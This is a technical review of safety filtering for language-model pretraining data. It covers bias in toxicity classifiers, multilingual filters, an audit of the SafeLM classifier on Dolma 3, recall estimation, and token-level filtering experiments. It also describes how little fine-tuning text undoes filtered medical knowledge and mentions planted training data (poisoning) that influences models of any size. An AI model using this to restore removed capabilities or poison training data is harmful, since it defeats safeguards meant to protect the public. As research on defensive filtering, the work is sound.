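The Wikipedia result is harder to reconcile with Luccioni and Viviano's finding that a perplexity filter based on Wikipedia removed most pages with many sexual terms. The difference may come from the requirement that each text name a well-known person, which excludes a lot of pornographic spam and leaves news, gossip and fan pages, whose prose is closer to an encyclopedia's. A quality filter may therefore remove the crudest pornography while keeping most other text that toxicity filters flag. Many of the flagged sentences were probably harmless, since the matches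 included phrases such as "married to". This makes the experiment weaker evidence that quality filters keep hateful text than that quality and toxicity scores measure different things.

### Hate without slurs, and harmless mentions of a group

A detector that relies on offensive words will miss hate that contains none, such as a politely worded claim that an ethnic group is naturally dishonest. *Lost in Moderation* measures this in five commercial moderation services, using queries from 2024. Half of each test set was hateful. The table compares Perspective with Amazon Comprehend, one of the most consistent services in the study.

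| Test set | Kind of hate | Perspective: hate missed | Perspective: harmless text flagged | Amazon: hate missed | Amazon: harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Explicit, long comments | 20.9% | 3.3% | 8.1% | 7.5% |
| SBIC | Implied, real posts | 55% | 21.8% | 25.1% | 12.9% |
| ToxiGen | Implied, partly machine-written | 75.4% | 1.2% | 51.9% | 7.2% |

Perspective missed three quarters of the implied hate in ToxiGen, but it still scored a randomly chosen hateful text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 83% of the time. A lower threshold would have caught much more of the hate, though it would also have flagged more harmless text. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) points out that the threshold settings may be causing some of the errors.

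The opposite mistake is to treat the name of a group as a sign of hate. On 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's text moderation service called 385 toxic, including at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. A pretraining filter with this fault would remove texts about Jewish history and religion along with antisemitic ones. Earlier research cited in the study found that Perspective often classed legitimate replies to antisemitism as hateful. HarmFormer similarly flags news reports that quote hateful remarks.

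These results are now partly out of date, because many platforms have moved to language models that apply a written policy. The newer systems do much better on standard tests but still treat groups unequally. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) audits four classifiers built on large language models. All four had a balanced accuracy above 0.95 on HateCheck, a set of hand-built test cases, but they applied different standards to different target groups. Older detectors can also lack any training examples for a group. *HateBench* (2025) gives refugees as an example of a group that human-written hate speech datasets may leave out.

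### Dialect and reclaimed slurs

The C4 blocklist removed documents in African American English far more often than other documents. *Data Caricatures* (2025) tests whether newer, mostly model-based filters do the same. The researchers collected 235,490 web pages in what they call African American Language and an equal number in White Mainstream English, then ran 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality. Thirteen of the 16 gave lower average scores to the African American Language pages, which makes those pages more likely to be removed. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their example of good text, even though an encyclopedia seems unlikely to lead a filter to favor informal dialect.

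Dialect may not be the only cause. A classifier trained on tweets selected the pages, and a manual check of pages with lower confidence scores found that many were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The study set a higher confidence threshold for the filter test, which should reduce this error but not remove it. Genre also matters, because about 12% of the African American documents found in C4 shared long strings of words with hip-hop lyrics, and most filters gave lyrics lower scores than tweets in the same dialect. A fairer comparison would use pages in each dialect that match in subject and genre.

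Reclaimed slurs are a harder case, because the same word can be an insult or a sign of belonging. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general language models, four moderation models and Perspective on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled by at least five members of the relevant community. No system reliably agreed with the community's judgment, and all did worst on slurs that Black communities had reclaimed. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

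The study is from November 2026, but its models are from 2024 and most are small, so newer ones may do better. The comparison also puts the moderation models at a disadvantage. Chance and Chang counted any "unsafe" label from Llama Guard as a prediction that the slur was derogatory, but Llama Guard may have flagged the post for something else in it.

The annotators answered on the assumption that the author belonged to the group in question. The author of a crawled page, however, is often unknown, and the text may give no clue to their identity. A better pretraining filter can't entirely solve this problem, so its developer has to choose between keeping some real abuse and removing some of a community's ordinary speech.

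### Nine classifiers for 1,811 languages

Nearly all this evidence is about English. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from Swiss universities, trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. To filter the training data, the developers built separate toxicity classifiers for English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese.

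In each classifier, the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa turns a document into a vector, and a small network specific to the document's language turns the vector into a toxicity score. Most of the labels came from ToxicCommons, the dataset behind *Toxicity of the Commons*. This dataset grades text on five kinds of harm, including religious bias and violence. Harmful examples were scarce, so the developers counted any text with a total grade above zero as toxic, whether the harm was mild or severe. They trained on equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts.

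They removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each language instead of setting a score threshold. Scores from separately trained classifiers aren't comparable, so a common threshold might remove 1% of the Polish pages and 40% of the Dutch ones. Removing a fixed share limits the damage from a badly calibrated classifier. The fastText model that flagged three quarters of OSCAR after training on tweets could have removed only 5% under this rule.

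But the share of toxic pages probably isn't 5% in every language. If a filter removes a share $c$ of the pages and the true prevalence is $\pi$, then even with a perfect ranking

$$\text{recall} \le \min\!\left(1, \frac{c}{\pi}\right), \qquad \text{precision} \le \min\!\left(1, \frac{\pi}{c}\right).$$

The table shows the best possible outcome of a 5% cut at three levels of prevalence.

| Toxic pages before filtering | Recall | Precision | Toxic pages after filtering |
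|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 50% | 100% | 5.3% |

In the first case, even a perfect classifier would remove four harmless pages for every toxic one. In the last, it would leave half of the toxic pages in the corpus. Real classifiers would do worse. For English, 5% is close to Mendu and colleagues' estimate that 3.9% of FineWeb pages are toxic, but the Apertus report includes no such estimate for the other eight languages.

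Removing a fixed share also means that the size of the filtered corpus can't reveal a bad classifier, because an excellent classifier and a useless one both remove 5%. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report no precision or recall for any of the nine classifiers. They did publish the classifiers, so speakers of each language could check the results by reading a few hundred removed pages.

The English filter covered less text than its description suggests. The developers did not apply it to FineWeb-Edu or DCLM-Edu, two web corpora selected for educational value, because they considered that selection sufficient filtering. FineWeb-Edu supplied the general English web text for the first 5 trillion tokens of the larger model's training, so the English toxicity classifier had no effect on that stage. Selecting for educational value is stricter than selecting for resemblance to OpenWebText and probably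 removes most pornography. It is less likely to remove well-written misinformation, such as the anti-vaccine pages that Altemir Marinas and colleagues found in an educational corpus.

The other languages, including Russian, Japanese and Arabic, had no toxicity classifier. The developers applied quality and toxicity filters only within the 20 languages with the most data, because the amount of text falls off quickly after those. For much of the training, they kept a random third of the pages in the remaining languages to preserve the balance between languages. Random sampling removes toxic and harmless pages at the same rate, so the share of toxic pages stays the same. It may still be the better choice for a language with very little text, where a weak classifier could delete scarce useful pages for little gain, but it is harder to defend for Russian or Japanese, which have far more text.

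Reusing an English classifier on another language is risky. Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025), in *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*, tested an English classifier for educational pages on 10,000 Portuguese documents. Its F1 was 0.48, compared with 0.77 for a classifier they trained on Portuguese. The English classifier may have been little better than one that rejects every page. Its precision of 0.45 and recall of 0.50 look like averages over the two classes, and if a tenth of the pages were educational, rejecting every page would give the same precision and recall, and an F1 of 0.47.

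That classifier was trained only on English text, so one built on a multilingual model such as XLM-RoBERTa would probably transfer better. A developer could, for example, try the Apertus classifier for Spanish on Catalan pages, but Hernández-Cano and colleagues don't report any such test.

The alternative is to train a classifier for each language on a large model's labels, as Mendu and colleagues did for English. Almeida and colleagues had GPT-4o grade about 200,000 Portuguese documents for toxicity, trained a small classifier on 180,000 of them, and got an F1 of 0.78 on the rest. As with HarmFormer, this F1 measures agreement with GPT-4o rather than with people. They attached the toxicity scores to the documents in their corpus so that later users can set their own threshold. The method should work for other widely used languages, but it requires a model that can judge toxicity in the language,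 which may not exist for many of the smallest of the 1,811 languages.

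## Auditing a safety classifier on the corpus it filtered: SafeLM on Dolma 3, 2026

Julian Minder and his co-authors ran a year-old toxicity classifier over more than a trillion tokens of text, then checked in 2026 what it had flagged. Most of the flagged documents were harmless. Developers who use someone else's toxicity classifier rarely check what it flags in their own corpus.

### A classifier for pages unsuited to a general audience

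Maini, Goyal and colleagues built the classifier for SafeLM, the 1.7-billion-parameter language model described in *Safety Pretraining* (2025). They wanted grades mainly to decide how to treat each page. They rewrote pages graded 1 to 3 in an educational style, and turned pages graded 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request. They also released the classifier, hoping it would become "a de-facto standard" for cleaning pretraining corpora.

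| Grade | Examples from the rubric |
|---|---|
| 0 | Suitable for everyone, including children |
| 1 | Mild swearing, casual mentions of alcohol |
| 2 | Minor insults, brief mentions of politics or religion, mild medical advice without a disclaimer |
| 3 | Stereotypes, non-graphic sexual content, brief mentions of weapons, self-harm or crime |
| 4 | Slurs, conspiracy theories, detailed references to illegal activities |
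| 5 | Hate speech, violent threats, instructions for harmful acts, personal data published without consent |

A page gets the highest grade whose criteria it meets. The grader judges whether the page suits schools and the general public, not whether a language model should learn from it. The rubric has no separate grade for topical pages, so a local news report that mentions a robbery would get a 3 if the grader applied it literally. One page that Maini and colleagues chose for rewriting is an image archive's entry for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota.

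GPT-4o-mini produced the labels by grading pages from FineWeb. An appendix lists the training mixture as 30,000 FineWeb pages, most of them safe, plus 3,000 toxic texts each from the forum 4chan, ToxiGen and a public collection of comments from Jigsaw. But elsewhere the paper gives the total as 10,000 examples. The toxic texts were meant to make the classifier useful beyond FineWeb.

The released version has 434 million parameters. It turns up to 2,048 tokens of text into a vector, from which a final layer picks one of the six grades. Because safe pages were so common, Maini and colleagues multiplied the training loss on every example graded above 0 by 100. This has much the same effect as showing the classifier each of those examples a hundred times. Suppose a page has a probability $p$ of deserving a 5 and otherwise deserves a 0. The trained classifier will then tend to give grade 5 a probability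 of

$$p' = \frac{100\,p}{100\,p + (1-p)}.$$

At $p = 1\%$, this is already 50%, which is enough to move a page from the safest grade to the most severe. Maini and colleagues chose the weight because they cared more about recall than about false positives.

The classifier found 89% of the held-out pages that GPT-4o-mini had graded 1 or higher and 66% of those graded 3 or higher. Llama Guard 3 found only 26% of the latter group. The classifier's F1 averaged over the six grades was 0.45, and the paper gives no precision. The published recalls are consistent with a test set containing only 151 pages graded 3 or higher. If so, sampling error alone gives the 66% a range of about 58% to 73%. For their own model, Maini and colleagues used the higher of two grades, one from a smaller version of the classifier and one from a prompted 7-billion-parameter language model. That combination found 75%,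 but developers who download only the released classifier don't get this benefit.

### What it flagged in Dolma 3

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, published in August 2026, Minder's team inserts short first-person moral comments into web pages so that a model trained on the pages also learns the commentator's values. They needed harmful documents for this, so they took about 1.15 trillion tokens from Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, and ran the released SafeLM classifier over the documents, skipping repeated copies within each file. This took 579 GPU-hours. They treated the 4.7% of deduplicated documents graded 3 or above as harmful.

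They then had Claude Opus 4.6, a large Anthropic model, re-grade two samples of flagged documents. The appendix doesn't explain how they drew the samples, and it reports no human grading.

| SafeLM grade | Share of deduplicated documents | Documents re-graded | Share given a lower grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.4% | None | Unknown |
| 1 | 9.7% | None | Unknown |
| 2 | 8.2% | None | Unknown |
| 3 | 2.7% | Part of a sample of 1,000 | 85% |
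| 4 | 1.0% | The rest of that sample | 98% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 975 | 97.3% |

Claude confirmed 26 (2.7%) of the 975 documents that SafeLM had graded severe. It gave 61% of the 975 a score of 0 or 1, which Minder's team counts as benign.

These figures concern exact grades, and a filter only has to put each document on the right side of the threshold. If Claude changed a 5 to a 3, removing the document was still correct. The appendix doesn't give the precision at the threshold, but its numbers set limits. Among documents that SafeLM graded 3, 15% stayed at 3 or higher. Among those it graded 4, the share could be anything from 2% to 100%, and among those it graded 5, from 2.7% to 39%. Weighting each grade by its share of the corpus gives

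$$\frac{2.7(0.15) + 1.0(0.02) + 1.0(0.027)}{4.7} \approx 10\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{2.7(0.15) + 1.0(1.00) + 1.0(0.39)}{4.7} \approx 38\%.$$

Going by Claude's grades, then, precision was between about 10% and 38%. The true value is probably well below 38%, because reaching it would require every document graded 4 to be harmful, and most of those graded 3 or 5 were not.

Claude re-graded as severe three of the 1,000 documents in the other sample, which the classifier had graded 3 or 4. Minder's team conclude that the classifier rarely underestimates severity within the flagged set. But documents graded 3 or 4 are 3.7 times as common as those graded 5, so even a low error rate leaves a sizeable share of the severe documents below grade 5. If the sample is representative, severe documents graded 3 or 4 make up 0.011% of the corpus, and severe documents graded 5 make up 0.027%. A filter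 that removed only grade 5 would therefore miss about three in ten of the severe documents in the flagged set. Because this estimate rests on three documents, the share missed could be anywhere from 8% to 54%.

Low precision did little harm to the main experiment. Minder's team preferred to flag too much because a wrongly flagged page only received a comment averaging 53 tokens, whereas a missed page received none. The same grades did more harm to a comparison model that did not learn from the flagged documents. It lost 27.6 billion tokens, or 5.5% of its training text. If harmful and harmless documents were about equally long, between 17 and 25 billion of those tokens were harmless. Each copy of a document in Dolma 3 also inherits the original's grade, so one wrong grade can remove the same useful page up to seven times.

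### What the classifier seems to have learned

The typical false positives at grade 5 were domain-registration records, piracy keywords, search-engine spam, safety data sheets and source code. Some of these suggest that the classifier reacts to alarming vocabulary regardless of its purpose. A safety data sheet, for instance, lists the ways a chemical product can injure or poison someone so that workers can avoid them.

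Domain-registration records are less clearly a mistake. They often contain a person's name, address and telephone number, and the rubric assigns a 5 to personal data published without consent. The classifier may have applied the rubric more literally than Claude did. A developer who wants to keep personal data out of a model might want these pages removed, though few people would group them with violent threats.

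The high grades for source code are harder to explain by vocabulary. More likely, the classifier was trained on too little code. Its safe examples came from FineWeb, while 9,000 toxic examples came from elsewhere, so it could have partly learned to give high grades to text that doesn't resemble a FineWeb page. The OSCAR classifiers probably failed for a similar reason. Code, keyword lists and registration records all lack ordinary paragraphs. Dolma 3 also includes text that Ettinger and colleagues extracted from PDF files, the usual format for safety data sheets. The hundredfold weight would worsen the problem, because slight uncertainty about an unfamiliar document could be enough for a high grade.

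An easy test would be to add a few thousand harmless examples of each kind to the training set and repeat the audit. A sharp rise in precision would indicate that unfamiliarity with such examples was the main problem.

Some of the disagreement may come from the graders, since SafeLM was trained on GPT-4o-mini's grades but Claude judged the results. Grades under this rubric vary a great deal between models. In Maini and colleagues' trials, Llama 3.1 8B gave a 4 to an article about robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and possible radiation exposure, and a smaller model gave a page of Christmas worksheets a 3 for illegal activity. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses the same rubric with Qwen 3 8B, another fairly small model, to grade a whole training set. Still, a difference in strictness can't easily explain why 61% of the supposedly severe documents were benign. Re-grading the same 975 documents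 with GPT-4o-mini would show how many of SafeLM's errors came from GPT-4o-mini.

### The documents nobody re-graded

Both audit samples came from flagged documents, so they can't be used to estimate how many harmful documents the classifier missed among the other 95.3%. Looking for documents graded 3 or 4 that deserved a higher harm grade doesn't help, because the filter has already caught them. Minder's team acknowledge that they did not measure false negatives below the threshold.

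The rest of the appendix doesn't measure them either, although the researchers had a suitable sample. They had assembled 5,000 documents, stratified by safety grade, to choose a model for writing the comments, but they scored only the comments, not the classifier's grades. Having Claude grade the documents too would have given a first estimate of recall for little extra work.

An earlier post, also called *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, reported that a model trained on filtered data was no safer than one trained on everything. How to interpret that result depends on the filter's recall, and a reader asked whether the filter had missed a lot of harmful content. The researchers replied that it "captures a large majority of toxic data", though far from perfectly, and that other studies had also found no benefit. The best published support for "a large majority" is the 66% recall that Maini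 and colleagues measured on FineWeb pages, using labels from GPT-4o-mini. At that recall, about a third of the harmful documents would have stayed in the filtered corpus.

The reader's explanation fits another experiment less well. Maini and colleagues trained one model only on pages graded 0 and another on the raw data, then fine-tuned both on mathematics problems. The model trained on pages graded 0 complied with harmful requests 43.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for the other. Their combined classifier had found 95% of the pages graded 1 or higher, so relatively little unsafe text should have remained in the filtered data. They suggest that the model trained on it had seen too few unsafe examples to learn how to respond to them.

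### Estimating recall from a sample

Estimating recall requires a sample from each side of the threshold. Let $N_1$ be the number of flagged documents and $N_0$ the number of unflagged ones. If a reviewer reads $n_1$ and $n_0$ of them at random and finds $h_1$ and $h_0$ harmful, then

$$\text{estimated recall} = \frac{N_1 h_1/n_1}{N_1 h_1/n_1 + N_0 h_0/n_0}.$$

*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) examines how badly small samples can mislead people about recall, a familiar problem in lawsuits, where a search has to find nearly all the relevant documents in a large archive. In Webber's example, a search retrieves 2,000 documents, of which half are relevant, and leaves behind 100,000, of which 3% are relevant. True recall is 25%. With 100 documents sampled from each group, the average estimate is 31%. About one time in twenty, the sample from the larger group contains no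 relevant documents, so recall appears perfect. Webber warns that people who evaluate their own systems therefore have an incentive to keep the sample small.

Finding nothing still sets an upper limit on what the filter missed. If a share $p$ of the unflagged pages is harmful, the chance of finding none among $n$ is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest share still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

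$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a reviewer finds no harmful pages in a sample of 1,000 unflagged pages, the upper limit on the harmful share of unflagged pages is about 0.3%. Among 100 million unflagged pages, that allows up to 300,000 harmful ones. If the filter had caught another 300,000, its recall could be as low as 50%.

For the rarest harms, a plain random sample has to be very large. In 100 million documents with the shares found in Dolma 3, SafeLM would flag about 38,000 that Claude considers severe. A reviewer would have to check about 68,000 unflagged documents and find no severe ones to show with 95% confidence that SafeLM had flagged at least 90% of all the severe documents.

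A stratified sample needs fewer documents. The developer groups the unflagged documents by score, samples each group separately, and multiplies the harmful share of each sample by the size of its group. The table applies this method to 100 million documents with Dolma 3's distribution of grades. The numbers of harmful documents found are invented.

| SafeLM grade | Documents | Sampled | Found harmful | Estimated misses |
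|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.4 million | 1,000 | 1 | 77,400 |
| 1 | 9.7 million | 1,000 | 10 | 97,000 |
| 2 | 8.2 million | 1,000 | 50 | 410,000 |
| Total | 95.3 million | 3,000 | 61 | 584,400 |

If a fifth of the 4.7 million flagged documents are harmful, the filter caught 940,000 harmful documents and its recall is 62%. Pooling the three samples without weights would give 61 harmful documents in 3,000, which would imply 1.9 million missed harmful documents and a recall of only 33%.

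Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from grade 0, the documents that look safest. Finding one harmful document in a sample of 1,000 is compatible with anything from about 2,000 to 430,000 in the whole group. Recall would be 65% at the low end of that range and 50% at the high end. Any further document review should therefore concentrate on grade 0, because it contains so many documents.

*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) measures how much stratified sampling improves estimates of a classifier's recall. The classifier identified paragraphs about wages, which made up only a small share of the notes from meetings with companies. The researchers compared random sampling with taking 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands, and repeated the draw 1,000 times. Both methods gave the right recall on average, about 95%, but stratifying cut the spread of the estimates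 from 0.034 to 0.014.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argue in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that stratified sampling is also practical for social media. The act is an EU law that requires platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation. Wei and colleagues interpret accuracy as precision and recall, and show in simulations that stratifying by a classifier's scores greatly reduces the labeling needed to estimate recall. A poor classifier spreads the harmful documents across all the strata, which makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias the estimated number of misses. Even a classifier with precision as low as SafeLM's could therefore be used.

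But the reviewer has to be far more accurate than the classifier. If Claude wrongly called one in 200 harmless documents harmful, it would add almost 480,000 false misses to the example above, nearly as many as the real ones. People would need to read the few dozen documents that Claude marked as harmful. They should also read some that it passed, because harmful documents that both models miss would inflate the recall estimate.

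## Harmful passages inside ordinary documents: token-level filtering, 2026

SafeLM assigns one grade to a whole document, as do most of the other filters described so far. This is a problem when only one passage is harmful. Suppose a 2,000-token page contains a harmful passage of 100 tokens. A classifier that averages over the page, as fastText does, gets 95% of its evidence from harmless text, so the page will probably stay in the corpus. If the classifier does flag the page, the developer loses 1,900 harmless tokens along with the 100 harmful ones.

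Language models can learn from short passages within longer documents. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, picked up some basic French from English pages that occasionally quoted a French sentence. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford mention this example in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (January 2026), where they filter individual tokens instead of whole documents.

Developers already edit inside documents to remove personal data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes scrubbing sensitive personal details from a whole pretraining corpus. Beam's developers also filtered out sexual and other "not safe for work" content, but postponed detection tailored to individual harms.

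### Medicine as a harmless stand-in

Rathi and Radford lacked the resources to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge instead, while preserving knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. They counted symptoms, treatments, physiology, virology and medical genetics as medical, but not psychiatry, public health or pregnancy, mostly to match their test exams. They trained on FineWeb-Edu because even their largest models did poorly on medical questions after training on ordinary FineWeb.

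The token classifier found no medical tokens in about 23% of the documents. In 37%, more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. A separate document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but only half of the tokens in those were medical, so document filtering discarded about one harmless token for every medical one. At least 19% of all documents passed the filter even though more than a tenth of their tokens were medical.

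The 23% is probably too low. If a classifier wrongly marked one harmless token in a thousand as medical, and its mistakes were independent, it would mark at least one token in 63% of harmless 1,000-token pages. The share of medical text in flagged documents also depends on the threshold. In *DETER* (November 2026), Maria Ios Glarou and Martin Jaggi used similar token labels and found that 71% of tokens were medical in documents like those in the top-scoring 5% of the corpus.

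### Labelling the tokens

No corpus with token-by-token medical labels was available, so Rathi and Radford derived labels from the internal activity of a language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity down into thousands of features, many of which respond to one recognisable theme. Theirs had about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. The labelling had four steps:

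1. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a description of each feature.
2. Claude Sonnet 4 sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. After dropping unreliable descriptions, the researchers had 600 medical features.
3. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were far more active on it than usual, by four standard deviations or more.
4. They extended the label to any neighbouring token on which at least one medical feature was active, and repeated this until nothing changed.

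Requiring two features guards against features that are too broad, such as a general health feature that also responds to biochemistry. The last step captures whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter" rather than just "catheter".

Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the entire corpus would have taken too much compute, so the researchers labelled 128,000 documents, about three quarters of them academic papers and books. They then trained a smaller classifier on 8.2 million of their tokens, half of them medical.

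### A classifier built from two language models

The word "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term, and the words that show which is meant may come after it. Rathi and Radford therefore wanted a classifier that uses the context on both sides. Their best design used two language models, one predicting text from left to right and the other from right to left. For each token, they joined the two models' internal representations and trained a linear classifier on the result, without changing the models.

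| Base model | Parameters | F1, papers and web pages | F1, web pages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-Large | 395 million | 0.794 | 0.812 |
| Small BERT-style model trained on FineWeb-Edu | 65 million | 0.808 | 0.834 |
| Pair trained on FineWeb-Edu | 2 × 61 million | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| Pair trained half on medical papers | 2 × 61 million | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| Larger pair | 2 × 113 million | 0.844 | 0.885 |
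| Largest pair | 2 × 224 million | 0.856 | 0.894 |

Rathi and Radford conclude that small models trained for the task beat large general ones. The smallest pair, which has under a third of ModernBERT-Large's parameters, supports this, but the largest pair is bigger than ModernBERT-Large. ModernBERT-Large might also have done better if Rathi and Radford had fine-tuned all of it, as the *Deep Ignorance* researchers did. Training on medical papers didn't help on web pages, which the filter has to process.

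The document classifier, built on the largest pair, had an F1 of 0.941 on web pages, higher than any token classifier. It still made a worse filter, because removing even a correctly flagged medical document also removes a lot of non-medical text.

By a rough calculation, scoring every token with the largest pair takes about 8% as much computation as training the study's largest model, which has 1.8 billion parameters. For a model with 20 billion parameters, the share would be under 1%, because scoring a token takes the same amount of computation whatever the size of the model being trained.

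### Masking and removal

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns by lowering its loss, the negative log-probability it assigns to each next token. With $m_t = 1$ for a medical token and $m_t = 0$ for any other, token filtering changes the loss on a document to

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} (1-m_t)\,\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Training then never rewards the model for predicting a medical token. Rathi and Radford tried two versions. In loss masking, the medical tokens stay visible as context, so the text remains coherent, but the model can still learn something about medical words from how they help predict later tokens. In removal, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, which hides the word but leaves gaps in the text.

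### How much medicine the filtered models lost

Rathi and Radford first trained models with 521 million parameters, filtering between 3% and 50% of the tokens. At any given loss on medical papers, token filtering gave a lower loss on biology papers than document filtering did, so it removed the same amount of medical knowledge with less damage to knowledge of biology.

They then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and calculated a compute slowdown for each. The slowdown is the compute used to train the filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same medical loss. At 1.8 billion parameters, it was about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for token removal. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

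The 7,000 figure is less reliable than the 30. In training runs of this kind, compute grows roughly with the square of model size, so one 7,000th of the compute corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters. The smallest model in the series had 61 million, so the figure is an extrapolation. Loss also exaggerates the effect of token filtering, because a model that was never trained to predict a drug's name will give it a tiny probability, whatever else it has learned about medicine.

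Filtered models' medical loss still falls as they grow, only more slowly than that of unfiltered models. A growing slowdown therefore doesn't mean that larger filtered models know less medicine than smaller ones.

Exam questions are a fairer test. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored around chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology and had no visible effect on other subjects. Claude Sonnet 4 also judged the models' free-form answers to common health questions. Token filtering made correct answers 10 times rarer according to the paper's text, or up to 20 times rarer according to a caption. Document filtering had a milder effect. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the unfiltered model listed symptoms, but the filtered models wrote about low temperatures.

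### Wrong labels and missed text

Rathi and Radford tested how labelling errors affect filtering by randomly flipping some of their best classifier's labels. The classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens, and flipping a tenth of its labels raises this to about 19%. A small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, and each further increase had a smaller effect.

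Real classifiers make less random mistakes. Random flips leave isolated medical words scattered through the corpus, whereas a classifier that consistently misses one subject may leave in whole passages about it. The experiment also changed both kinds of error at once, so it can't separate the effect of missed medical tokens from that of wrongly removed non-medical ones.

Imprecise labels did less damage. The researchers trained some token classifiers on labels copied from each token's sentence or document, and these were only slightly worse as filters. In another test, a large token classifier outperformed the much weaker one that had labeled its training data. A document classifier trained in the same way did worse than the one that had labeled its data.

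Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, separately studied the effect of text that a filter misses. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to keep out. The model's Spanish improved quickly when even a small share of the Spanish stories escaped the filter. That small share was still a lot of text, since their figures imply about 720 million Spanish tokens in total, and a filter that missed 1% would have left in about 7 million.

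One method limits the damage from harmful text that goes unflagged. It reserves a small part of the network for flagged text, lets that text update only the reserved part, and deletes the part after training. In an experiment where Spanish stories were the text to be removed, unflagged stories also changed mostly the reserved part. When a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was unflagged, the model learned only as much from it as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens. In a second experiment, which removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, using the method was equivalent to losing about 5% of the training compute.

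The two papers differ on what happens with larger models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew. Shilov and colleagues expect larger models to need more accurate classifiers, because research on deliberately planted training data found that a roughly constant number of documents can influence a model of any size. Both could be right, because Rathi and Radford measured slowdown relative to unfiltered models, while the risk of misuse depends on how much the filtered model knows. Rathi and Radford accept that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

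Classifier errors matter in a second way in *DETER*, because Glarou and Jaggi also trained their models to do badly on medical text. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered corpus, they took one "suppression" step, which made the most medical documents harder for the model to predict. The model can still learn medicine from a document the classifier misses, unless suppression on other documents counteracts it. Wrongly flagging a document can do more harm than just removing it from the corpus, because suppression may train the model to do badly on useful text.

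They therefore used different thresholds for filtering and suppression. The filter removed 99% of medical documents at low precision, while suppression used a set with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.51. The researchers calculated all these figures by treating another language model's labels as correct. That model had an F1 of 0.89 on 300 documents they labelled by hand, so the filter's true recall could be lower than 99%.

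### How quickly the knowledge returns

Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned their models on papers from PubMed, an archive of medical research. They measured how much text each model needed before it could predict other PubMed papers as well as an unfiltered model could. The table gives the results in millions of tokens.

| Method | 113 million parameters | 224 million | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
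| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering (removal) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering and suppression | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, 0.10 million tokens is about 22 papers of typical length. Even with suppression, an attacker would need fewer than 500 papers, which are easy to obtain. Token filtering became harder to undo as the models grew, but document filtering did not. Part of the last increase for token filtering may come from a stricter threshold, since the researchers filtered 20% of tokens at the largest size instead of 15%. Rathi and Radford found a larger advantage at 1.8 billion parameters, where undoing removal took nearly nine times as much fine-tuning text as undoing document filtering, and undoing masking took twice as much.

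However, a model trained on web pages can improve a lot on PubMed by learning how research papers are written, without learning much medicine. In the 521-million-parameter model, document filtering raised the loss on correct answers to medical questions by 1.37 nats per token. After enough fine-tuning for the model to match the unfiltered one on PubMed, the gap on those questions was 1.54. Some of that gap probably comes from the fine-tuning itself, which also made the model worse at questions on other subjects. Even so, the table probably understates how much text an attacker would need to restore useful knowledge. The *Deep Ignorance* models were still behind on question tests after 305 million tokens of fine-tuning.

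### From medicine to rare or toxic text

The token classifier in *DETER* marks 9.2% of FineWeb-Edu as medical at the threshold with the best F1. Harmful text on other subjects may be much rarer, and rarity lowers precision for tokens as it does for documents. A token classifier that finds 90% of the harmful tokens and wrongly flags 1% of the others has a precision of about 90% if 9% of tokens are harmful, but under 1% if 0.01% are, as might be the case for weapons-related text. Even then, deleting every flagged token would remove only about 1% of the corpus.

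Labels would also be harder to get. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that a sparse autoencoder with 600 medical features may have none for a narrow weapons topic. A large model could plausibly label sentences instead, since their classifiers worked well with imprecise labels. However, the large model would have to be able to identify the dangerous sentences.

It is hard to say whether missed text would matter more or less for a rare subject than for medicine. Medical facts appear on so many pages that a filter has to catch nearly all of them. A rare fact may appear on only a few pages, but the model may still learn it if the filter misses one. None of these experiments used a subject rare enough to test this.

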